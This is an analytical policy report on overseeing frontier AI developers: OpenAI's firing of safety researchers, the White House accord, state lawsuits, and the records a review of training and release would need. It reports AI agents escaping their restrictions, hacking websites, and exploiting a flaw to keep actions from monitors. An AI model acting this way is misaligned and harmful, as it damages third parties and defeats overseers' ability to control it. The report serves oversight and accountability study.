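| Did they mishandle secrets? | Yes, more than once, and not only in dealings with an outside evaluator | They never shared confidential information outside the company | The investigators' file, and the documents Balesni sent |
| Did using Signal break the rules? | OpenAI had not approved it, but it was not the sole reason | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice | The written policy, and how OpenAI treated others who used Signal |
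| What did Wang do wrong? | Her access to an executive's email was not itself the problem | OpenAI gave that access as the reason; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | Access logs, and her request a year earlier to lose the access |
| Did their safety concerns matter? | No | Yes, and the stated reasons were a pretext | Managers' messages about them from before the leak |

Even the subject of the alleged leak is uncertain. Hindustan Times describes it as the internal design of OpenAI's models, while *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information was about the architecture of the company's infrastructure.

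The disappearing messages are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose that eight in ten leakers would use them, but so would half of the innocent researchers. An investigator who began with a 10% suspicion should then raise it only to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.15.

Unusually, the employer could not see the records. The deletions also hurt the researchers, who lost the messages that might have cleared them.

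The researchers' outspokenness is also weak evidence of a pretext. People who worried about losing the ability to see models' reasoning had the most cause to talk to Greenblatt, who was writing about it, so an honest inquiry into suspected leaks to Greenblatt would have reached the same people. A better test would be to compare the researchers with the other employees whom security staff questioned. The claim of a pretext would look much stronger if OpenAI kept some employees who had also used disappearing messages with outsiders but had raised no concerns.

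Some of the claims would be easy to check. The three wrote that their outside contacts took place "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Those directors and executives know whether this is true and what they approved. The scope of their approval matters because permission to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt may not have covered every message to him.

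OpenAI had good reason to guard its secrets more closely. Employees had complained for years that its controls were too lax, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. On 13 October, the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Anthropic also tells its staff not to share model architectures with METR. But OpenAI's need for secrecy doesn't show that these three people broke a rule, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence that could show they did.

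OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for "allegedly leaking information", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Aschenbrenner says the company told him exactly which action he was dismissed for. Mowshowitz thinks this made OpenAI look worse, which may explain why it said so little in 2026. However, when the company gives a reason, the remaining employees at least know what to avoid.

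### What employees may stop mentioning

Staff often know things that a company's formal answers leave out. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that models could ship on time. Constantin takes this from a letter by House Democrats, who relied on the New York Times. The Democrats complained that OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter about its safety had not mentioned the warnings. An evaluator who heard about such a warning from a colleague could ask for the message and the reply.

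Suppose that ten employees know about a message like this and that each would mention it to an evaluator with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The evaluator hears of it with probability

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

If worry about their jobs cuts each employee's probability to 0.05, the figure falls to

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

In practice the loss could be larger, because the same news frightens all ten at once.

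Whether or not OpenAI treated the three fairly, employees who don't know which rule their colleagues broke can't tell whether their own conversations break it too, so their safest course is to say nothing. If the three did leak secrets, OpenAI could reassure everyone else without revealing those secrets by describing the offence in general terms, for example as sending design documents to someone without clearance.

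That is an argument about incentives, and the evidence that employees have gone quiet is thin. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He is in a position to hear this, but he is a party to the dispute, and no named current employee has confirmed it. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's staff had not commented on the dismissals. Their silence could reflect fear, legal advice or a belief that the company was right. METR could best judge whether employees had become less forthcoming, but it declined to discuss the dismissals with NPR, whose report KJZZ carried.

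The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with outside evaluators. That has not happened, since METR was among the organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. But engineers may still be unwilling to talk to METR. A count of how often employees approached evaluators before and after October would be better evidence of their willingness, if the evaluators published it without names.

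### What California law covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or can investigate. The protection applies only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company.

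METR is not on that list. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations and thinks there probably shouldn't be one. A right to disclose to any private group would be hard to limit, since almost anyone can found a safety organisation and an employee could use one to pass secrets to a rival. This objection is much weaker for an evaluator that the company has admitted, vetted and bound to confidentiality. Legislators could add these evaluators to the list of protected recipients without protecting leaks to anyone else.

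OpenAI's policy had the same gap in 2024. Whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's staff agreements could penalise people who took concerns to regulators. A spokeswoman answered that company policy protected reports to any government agency, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). She did not mention private evaluators, which had a much smaller role at the time.

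The three might still have a claim under the Act. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning colleagues that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. A warning to a manager could count as a protected report if the danger was serious enough, but messages to Greenblatt would not. A court would therefore have to decide why OpenAI acted, and could order both sides to produce documents the public has not seen.

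### Protecting the people evaluators talk to

The simplest protection is a letter from the company to each named contact, stating which subjects he may discuss, over which channels, and whom to ask when in doubt. Such a letter would have settled whether Korbak could use Signal with an investigator he was supposed to be helping. In their own letter, which Mowshowitz quotes, the three asked for something close to this so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". But naming contacts may lead everyone else to conclude that they should keep quiet. Anthropic's rule for METR avoids this, since employees should share information unless it falls into a listed category.

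A developer could also agree to tell an evaluator before it removes a contact, or on the same day in a security emergency, without having to give a reason. The evaluator could then ask for a replacement and a private conversation with the person leaving, and could report the change if it hampered the work. METR had already published its Hugging Face findings when Korbak lost his job, so notice would have made little difference to that inquiry. Notice would matter more during an assessment of a training run, when a new contact might need weeks to learn which records are missing.

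OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a fair reason not to publish its file on the three. An outside reviewer, perhaps a retired judge, could read the file in confidence, hear the employee, and publish only whether the evidence supported the stated reason. The reviewer should also see how the company treated others who did the same thing. These reviews would cost little if limited to people who work with evaluators or hold senior safety posts. Their main weakness is that the company's own investigators would assemble the file, so the reviewer would need the right to question witnesses and request further records.

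Confidential interviews would help employees who don't want their names on any list. In 2024 OpenAI's inquiry into Sam Altman's conduct gave staff no way to share information confidentially, according to a Washington Post report that Transformer cites. An evaluator can meet employees away from company devices and publish nothing that identifies them. But if only three people attended a meeting, almost any account of it will point to one of them. A company that can ask employees to unlock their phones can also find out who has talked to evaluators, so it would need to promise not to search for such contacts unless an outside reviewer agrees.

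### Who may review hiring and firing

OpenAI's executives currently appear to make the final decision on dismissals from safety posts. The published powers of the board's Safety and Security Committee cover releases. The committee received the researchers' letter, but there is no public indication that it has examined the case.

The terms that let OpenAI reorganise its business in 2025 may provide a legal route for questioning such dismissals. OpenAI committed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors would consider only its mission when making safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning over the restructuring, regards this commitment as the most important. If dismissing the main contact for a safety inquiry is such a decision, the directors should judge it by that standard, and an attorney general could ask whether they did.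 OpenAI could reply that the dismissal was an ordinary personnel matter for managers, but that would be easier to accept for dismissing a single engineer than for dismissing three prominent safety researchers on the same day.

Congress could also demand an explanation. In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and requested answers by 13 November. OpenAI did not have to reply. But Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that the party gains the power to issue subpoenas on 3 January 2027. A committee could then demand the investigators' file, although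 a political hearing is a poor place to judge an individual's conduct.

Reviewing dismissals would still miss much of a company's power over its safety staff. As with construction hiring, a decision not to hire someone may leave no useful record. A company can also move people without dismissing them. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives a reasonable case for such a move, since specialists who sit with the engineers may have more influence than a separate team whose warnings nobody acts on. But an evaluator might lose the one group that could explain how the company's risk assessments fit together. The directors and embedded evaluators could ask for a quarterly list of safety posts, vacancies, transfers and departures. The list would show them whom to ask for an interview, though it would not reveal anyone's motives.

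## The White House accord and the laws beside it

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a safety accord at the White House with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Two days later, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers. The accord is a set of promises that each company makes about its own conduct, so it is not strictly a joint body, but it does give outside auditors and company directors a part in overseeing how models are trained and released. Governments in Europe and the United States also have legal powers over these companies that don't depend on the accord.

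### What the companies promised

The accord's full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence, and "frontier" refers to the most advanced models. Trump published the document on his social network, Truth Social. One of its two pages is for signatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

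ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* contains most of the accord's text. Each company commits to internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, "during training and deployment". The controls should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent committee of directors receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company deals with what they find. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that legislators might turn the commitments into law.

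The accord mentions training, so it is broader than the old safety board of OpenAI and Microsoft, which considered only releases. However, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company chose to monitor 10% of its training runs and did so, an auditor could truthfully report that the controls work as intended, although nobody is watching the other 90%. To judge whether 10% is enough, the auditor would need an outside standard. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor.

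Companies' current plans may be fairly modest. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

The clauses that ANI quotes set no deadline. They give the auditor no right to choose which records to read, to interview staff in private or to publish anything, and no way to delay a release. The directors' committee could presumably delay a release, if its own company lets it.

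### Who would notice a breach

Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee on AI safety, but he named no members and did not explain how it would work. He has since put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, and says Clayton's task is to keep the United States dominant in AI. The administration has not said how it will monitor the companies' compliance with the accord, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Trump calls the accord "morally binding" and wants the companies to police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms similarly and adds that the companies were to press ahead and sound optimistic.

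The accord sets no penalty for a breach, but other laws might. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes a suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, could punish a company that publicly makes these promises and then fails to keep them. The FTC can demand documents during an investigation. For a first deception, it usually obtains an order requiring the company to change its conduct, and it can seek fines if the company breaks the order. It would also need a promise specific enough to be proved false. It could easily show that a company had no outside auditor, but would struggle to prove that the company's controls were not "robust". The threat of FTC action therefore gives companies much more reason to appoint auditors and committees than to make them effective.

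Anthropic and OpenAI both made agreements with outside evaluators in the autumn, and OpenAI presented its own as part of its commitments under the accord. The accord probably did little to bring about these agreements, since the heads of both companies had backed embedded evaluators before the signing.

It is harder to tell what Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have done to carry out the accord. Google and Meta took part in METR's review of internal agents, but that was in the spring. None of the signatories has to report publicly, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company that has announced nothing has hired a strict auditor or none at all. A public list of each company's auditor, the starting date and the subjects covered would remove much of this doubt without revealing trade secrets.

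Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and executives from AMD and Palantir attended the meeting, but their companies did not sign. Microsoft's missing signature matters because the company can run OpenAI's models on its own servers, as it did in the Indian test.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have reportedly formed a standards body. The report comes from a news aggregator, not the companies, so the body is best treated as a proposal. It would fit the accord's commitment to regular meetings and could supply the missing standard for auditors. But if only the three developers vote on that standard, they will be tempted to define adequate monitoring as roughly what they already do. Giving a vote to evaluators and to the operators of hospitals or power grids would help, because they would suffer some of the harm from a weak standard.

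### The government's own testers

The Commerce Department has a small centre that tests AI models. It started in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It works jointly with companies under contract. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. They gave the centre access to major new models before and after public release. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* lists the centre's tasks in 2025, including making more voluntary agreements and leading evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks.

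The agreements let the centre run its own tests on a model, which is better than reading a developer's account of a test. But they don't give it the power to demand logs of what a company's agents did during training or to delay a release. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that an agent's steps matter because testers who check only whether it booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

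On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review of certain frontier models before release, according to PPC Land. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called it an important step, Fortune (2026) reported. The following week, officials told the AI-testing centre to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They had also made it take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) described smaller AI companies' unhappiness with the secrecy around the government's rules.

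OpenAI argued for preserving the centre's role, perhaps because it valued the centre's expertise. It may also have preferred a civilian tester, which could publish its findings but not block a release, to security officials, who might slow a release down.

In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. By then the centre had no permanent head. The White House had forced out one director within days of his appointment in April, and his replacement had resigned after a few months. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

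Some people think closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics fear that officials will soften findings that embarrass the industry. The halt to publication seems more serious. If the centre still issued reports, outsiders could compare its findings before and after the change in reporting line and look for signs of pressure. Without reports, the change could alter the centre's conclusions and nobody outside the government would know.

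### Records that governments can demand

A government with legal powers can insist on seeing records, but those powers vary in scope and some have not started yet.

| Power | What officials can demand | Starting | Progress by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Technical documents, further information and access to a model | August 2026 | Less than four months old |
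| Illinois law | An independent audit every year | 2028 | Not yet due |
| California attorney general's subpoena | Documents and answers about security incidents | Around the end of September 2026 | Some documents; the state calls them inadequate |
| California's lawsuit | Documents and sworn testimony, under a judge's supervision | After filing on 16 November 2026 | Just begun |
| FTC investigation | Documents from companies across the industry | Autumn 2026 or earlier | Under way |

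The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep documents on how they trained and tested them. This duty is valuable in itself because a regulator cannot demand a record that nobody made. The Commission can ask for these documents and for anything else it needs to judge whether a developer has complied. If the answers are not enough, it can examine the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to source code. It can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

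A developer that gives incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. Suppose that skipping a risk assessment would bring a release forward and earn the company €100 million. If the Commission has a 20% chance of finding out, the expected fine is

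0.2 × €1.5 billion = €300 million,

which is three times the gain. If careful record-keeping by the company cuts the chance to 2%, the expected fine falls to €30 million, and skipping the assessment pays again. The Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer before it imposes a fine, so it would have had to move unusually fast to fine anyone by November.

The Act applies less clearly to training, because it generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal model, so the Commission would have a weaker claim to records about them than about the few that ran on a released model.

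Illinois will require annual independent audits of AI developers from 2028. Under the accord, a company can drop an audit if it dislikes the result, but it can't drop one required by law. Developers will still train and release many models before the first Illinois audit is due. The audit's value will depend on whether auditors can choose which records to read.

As passed in 2025, the California act that protects some whistleblowers also requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. A violation can cost up to $1 million. The act defines these incidents narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. An agent that breaks into a website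 and harms nobody may meet neither condition, so a developer could comply with the reporting rule without telling the state about dozens of escapes.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September. He then served OpenAI with a subpoena that also covered other security incidents, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Bonta sued about seven weeks later.

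In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate monitoring and misled the public about its precautions. He says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses it of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. Bonta makes these claims on "information and belief", and no court has ruled on them. The suit relies on California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

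OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). The state disputes this and points to an agent that broke into an Australian government health statistics site in June. Pusateri also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company had identified. He told the Associated Press that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, among other steps (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

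NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that 80 is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. If the state has reported the admission correctly, its investigation has produced at least one important fact that voluntary reviews had not. But the number is hard to interpret without the underlying records. "Losing control" could describe an agent that opened a forbidden web page or one that stole passwords, and 80 cases among a thousand tests would be far more alarming than 80 among ten million.

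The list may also be incomplete. Bonta notes that OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it. Investigators could estimate how many other incidents OpenAI missed by comparing its list with one from another source. Suppose that the owners of affected websites independently report 20 incidents, and 16 of them are among OpenAI's 80. The company has then caught 16/20, or 80%, of the incidents in the outside sample. If it caught the same share of all incidents, the total is about

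80 / 0.8 = 100.

If only five of the 20 appear on the list, the estimate rises to 320. The method would still miss harmless incidents that no website owner noticed, and it would underestimate the total if OpenAI mostly lists the cases that outsiders have already reported.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he alleges. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that a judge could order better monitoring of agents. He also thought that discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. A judge can punish a company that refuses, but may also keep trade secrets out of public view.

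Myrow reports that fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its Hugging Face records. The demand is useful even before anyone reads the records, because a court can penalise a company for destroying evidence it knew it had to keep. In the example of the 200 files, removing them carried no such risk.

The states are not always precise about what they are investigating. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" the experimental model in July, although the attack began in an internal test. The wording could matter in court if a law applies only to released models.

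Florida's attorney general has gone furthest towards stopping training. He asked a court to temporarily bar OpenAI from continuing to work on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a judge agreed, OpenAI would have to admit an overseer to keep training, which no evaluator could require by contract.

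### Voluntary terms or legal demands?

Speed is the most obvious advantage of voluntary terms. The six companies signed the accord less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, whereas the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained its powers over general-purpose models more than five years later. A statute can also be out of date by the time it takes effect, while companies that meet regularly can revise their standards as models improve. The Cato Institute adds that companies can choose expert auditors without waiting for the government to license them, and that audits would help courts tell recklessness from an accident.

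The accord was reached quickly partly because it left out the hard questions of what counts as adequate monitoring, what auditors may read and what happens to a company that ignores its auditors. A legislature would have had to settle at least some of these. Companies can also choose their own auditors, which lets them pick lenient ones.

The Hugging Face inquiry is better evidence for relying on consent. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts within weeks, while Bonta's subpoenas, if his account is right, produced a few dozen redacted messages. A company has good reason to be more open with researchers than with a prosecutor, who may use the records to sue it. Bonta's complaint draws partly on OpenAI's published disclosures, so other developers may conclude that disclosure increases their legal risk and publish less about their next incident.

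But the agreed scope of that inquiry left out whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate, which is now the central question in California's suit. The attorney general can ask a court to enforce a subpoena if the first reply is incomplete, while an evaluator in the same position can only complain.

A settlement could combine some of the advantages of both. OpenAI might agree to an outside auditor with defined access to training records, and a judge could enforce the agreement, much as a court backed the steel industry's committees in 1974. The parties could settle sooner than a legislature could pass a statute, and OpenAI could not withdraw when it disliked a finding. But the public might learn less, because most of the evidence may stay in the lawyers' files if the case ends before trial. California could reduce that loss by requiring, as a condition of settling, that the incident list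 be published with dates and a short description of each case.

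## Comparing the cases, and what a check on training and release would need

In all eight cases, the overseers depended in some way on what the party they oversaw had recorded. For example, if California's lawsuit produces a list of OpenAI's incidents, the list will contain only those that OpenAI noticed and wrote down. Two cases fit the table below only loosely, because the dismissals at OpenAI concern the people evaluators talk to, and the White House accord leaves each company to set up its own overseers.

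| Case | Who appoints the overseers | Who holds the records | What the overseers can do alone | How concealment or dispute came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hometown plans | Contractors, unions and community groups | Unions and contractors | Approve or reject a trade's programme | Federal auditors interviewed workers; community groups had members still waiting for jobs | Under half of the promised placements; stricter terms for some trades |
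| Korean commission | Each side nominates two countries | The two commands | Inspect at ten named ports; official findings need both pairs to agree | Members disagreed about Uiju; Czech files later revealed collusion | The UN Command ended inspection in 1956 |
| WADA and the Moscow laboratory | Governments and the sports movement | The laboratory, though a whistleblower gave WADA a copy | Propose penalties, which a court of arbitration decides if contested | WADA compared two databases and recovered deleted logs | Two years of penalties; sanctions against 291 athletes |
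| Deployment Safety Board | Presumably OpenAI and Microsoft, which named no members | Both companies | Approve releases, with no known way to enforce a refusal | Bing behaved strangely; a former employee spoke out | Microsoft admitted the test; the board disappeared from public accounts |
| METR's 2026 reviews | METR, once a company invites it | The companies | Reach its own conclusions and publish them, minus redactions | Hugging Face noticed the attack; investigators noticed missing transcripts | OpenAI supplied more transcripts; the explanation of the attack changed |
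| Embedded evaluators | The companies choose the organisations | The companies | Publish within agreed terms | Evaluators and critics compared OpenAI's terms with Altman's promise | Transluce expects broader access in 2027 |
| Dismissals at OpenAI | OpenAI employs the evaluators' contacts | OpenAI, except for deleted messages | Contacts can speak up but have no formal power | The three researchers published a letter | Questions from Congress; no known outside review |
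| White House accord | Each company picks its auditor and directors' committee | The companies | Assess controls; the accord gives auditors no right to publish or halt | Companies need not report, so a breach may stay hidden | Little public information about four of the six signatories |

### Recurring failures

A company that never submits a decision for review doesn't need to conceal anything from the reviewers. The clearest example is Microsoft's test in India, which went ahead without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. In Korea, a commander could similarly avoid inspection by using a port where the commission had no inspectors. The Hugging Face inquiry differs because the victim already knew about the attack, so OpenAI could not have kept it from being reviewed.

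The Moscow laboratory is the obvious case of altered records, and the first batch of transcripts that OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators was incomplete. The main fault in the hometown plans, however, was the loose definition of a placement, which more accurate records would not have fixed.

Only the Korean commission clearly suffered from deadlock, which requires overseers with equal votes and opposing loyalties. WADA's Executive Committee was unanimous when it proposed penalties against Russia. METR, Apollo and Transluce each write their own reports, so they can disagree without blocking one another. The Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of two companies, may have been prone to deadlock, but neither company has said how the board reached decisions.

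METR's reviews are the best example of how control over publication weakens a finding, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In Chicago, the unions and contractors had no such control. The coalition could announce that the plan had failed, because its own members were still out of work.

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak removed a person who had helped outsiders understand its records. But losing an insider does not always hurt the overseers. Grigory Rodchenkov described the Russian scheme after leaving the Moscow laboratory, and Daniel Kokotajlo described the Indian test after leaving OpenAI. People who leave may talk more freely, but they can no longer tell an evaluator what happened last week or open a file.

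Many findings had little effect because nobody had to act on them. Federal officials found that hundreds of trades had missed their goals, but they rarely barred a contractor. Transluce can take its findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is free to ignore them. WADA is the exception, because its rules let a court of arbitration impose penalties after a finding of non-compliance.

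Fixing one of these failures may achieve little while the others remain. Suppose that an outside body can stop a dangerous release only if the company submits it, the records are complete, the reviewers agree, they can report what they found, and somebody acts on the report. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the body stops

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

of dangerous releases. If one step becomes completely reliable, the figure rises only to 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

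### A board that could overrule Meta

Meta's Oversight Board had the power to make binding decisions, which most of these bodies lacked. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched it in 2019 to review decisions about what users may post. If the Board rules that a post must stay up or come down, Meta has to comply. According to the Oversight Board's *transparency reports Q4 2020, Q1 & Q2 2021*, it had decided 11 cases by the end of June 2021 and overturned the company's decision in eight of them.

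The company, then called Facebook, still controlled what the Board knew. Under a programme called cross-check, it sent posts by certain prominent users for extra internal review before enforcing its rules against them. When Facebook asked the Board to review its suspension of Donald Trump, it also asked how to treat political leaders' accounts. It did not mention cross-check until the Board asked whether Trump's account had gone through ordinary moderation.

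The Board upheld the suspension in May 2021 but faulted the penalty, and it asked for error rates under cross-check. Facebook replied that it could not measure them and that the programme covered only a "small number of decisions". The Wall Street Journal then reported that cross-check had grown to include at least 5.8 million users in 2020. In a briefing, Facebook told the Board that it completed an average of just under 10,000 cross-check reviews a day, which comes to more than three million a year. Facebook admitted that it should not have called the number small.

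Facebook answered 130 of the Oversight Board's 156 questions in full (83%) and 12 in part, and declined to answer 14. These figures cover only the questions the Board knew to ask. The Board reports that Facebook declined several times to describe a user's earlier behaviour, which Facebook considered irrelevant to the case. A company that decides which facts are relevant can narrow a review even if all its answers are true.

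Facebook had published an article about cross-check in 2018, and the Board never directly asked how large the programme was. But the Board had little reason to ask, because Facebook had left the programme out of the case file. After the Journal's reporting, Facebook agreed to give the Board the documents the newspaper had described and to provide more context in future cases.

The binding power had some effect beyond the cases the Board decided. Before taking a case, the Board asked Facebook to confirm that it was eligible, and in 38 cases Facebook looked again and found that its original decision had been wrong. It corrected 35 of them, and users had already deleted the other three posts. The prospect of a binding ruling probably made the company check its own work more carefully. However, the Board's binding power covered only individual posts. It could only make recommendations about a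 system like cross-check, and Facebook took "no further action" on the recommendation about error rates.

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two of the Board's members, proposes similar bodies for AI developers. Each body would have funding that the company cannot withdraw, members with fixed terms whom the company can remove only for cause, and the power to make some binding decisions. These protections would make it harder for a developer to retaliate against a reviewer. But the paper's minimum conditions omit a right to the company's records, which is surprising given what happened to the Board in 2021. Without that right, an independent, well-funded body with the power to block a release could still approve a dangerous model because nobody had told it about the relevant test.

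### Records of a training run

To judge a training run, a body first needs a register of all the developer's large runs, including abandoned ones. Each entry should give the start date, the purpose, the computers used and the person responsible. Without a register, the body can't know that a run is missing from the files it receives. The provider of the computers could supply a second list, because a large run uses a lot of its equipment.

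The body also needs a list of checkpoints. If a model starts to behave badly in the sixth week of training, evaluators can test the copies saved in weeks four, five and six to find out when the change began. A developer that keeps only the final model destroys this evidence, even if it does so to save storage.

Monitoring records should show which activity the company watched as well as what the monitors found. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published after the Hugging Face attack, says that the company's earlier monitoring had concentrated on the workloads it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run that used tools. An empty list of alerts from before the attack would therefore have been very weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

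OpenAI also disclosed a figure that could help outsiders check its coverage. It estimated that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of the inference (running a model to produce output) that it monitors. If a company says it monitors everything, and its models use 100 units of computing, the monitors should use about 20. If its internal accounts show that they used 5, it probably monitored only about

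5 / (0.2 × 100) = 25%

of the activity. OpenAI says that the cost varies a lot between workloads, so this could expose a large gap but not a small one. Its advantage is that the accounts exist for financial reasons, and nobody prepared them for a safety reviewer.

An incident log should record times, because a company can follow a good rule too slowly. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, its teams are expected to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. If the alert had the highest priority, the teams took roughly two hours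 longer than the rule allowed. They may have had a good reason, such as an initial judgement that the alert was false. The log should record who made any such judgement and when.

An incident log can also have gaps that no employee intended. METR and Redwood's summer review found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. A reviewer therefore needs some records from outside the company, and many may exist for OpenAI. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Those organisations' server logs could show whether OpenAI's list of incidents has wrong dates or omissions.

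### Records of a release decision

To check a release, the body needs the result of every safety test, including the failed, repeated and abandoned ones. The developer should list the tests before it knows the results. Otherwise it can drop a test that went badly and say it was never planned. The list should also give the number of attempts at each test.

The file should include dissent from staff. An engineer who thinks a test was too easy may be wrong, but reviewers can use her objection to decide what to examine. Asking each senior member of the safety team to sign as agreeing or disagreeing would make it harder to leave an objection out. Signatures would not help much if people signed as agreeing because they feared for their jobs, so the body would still need private interviews.

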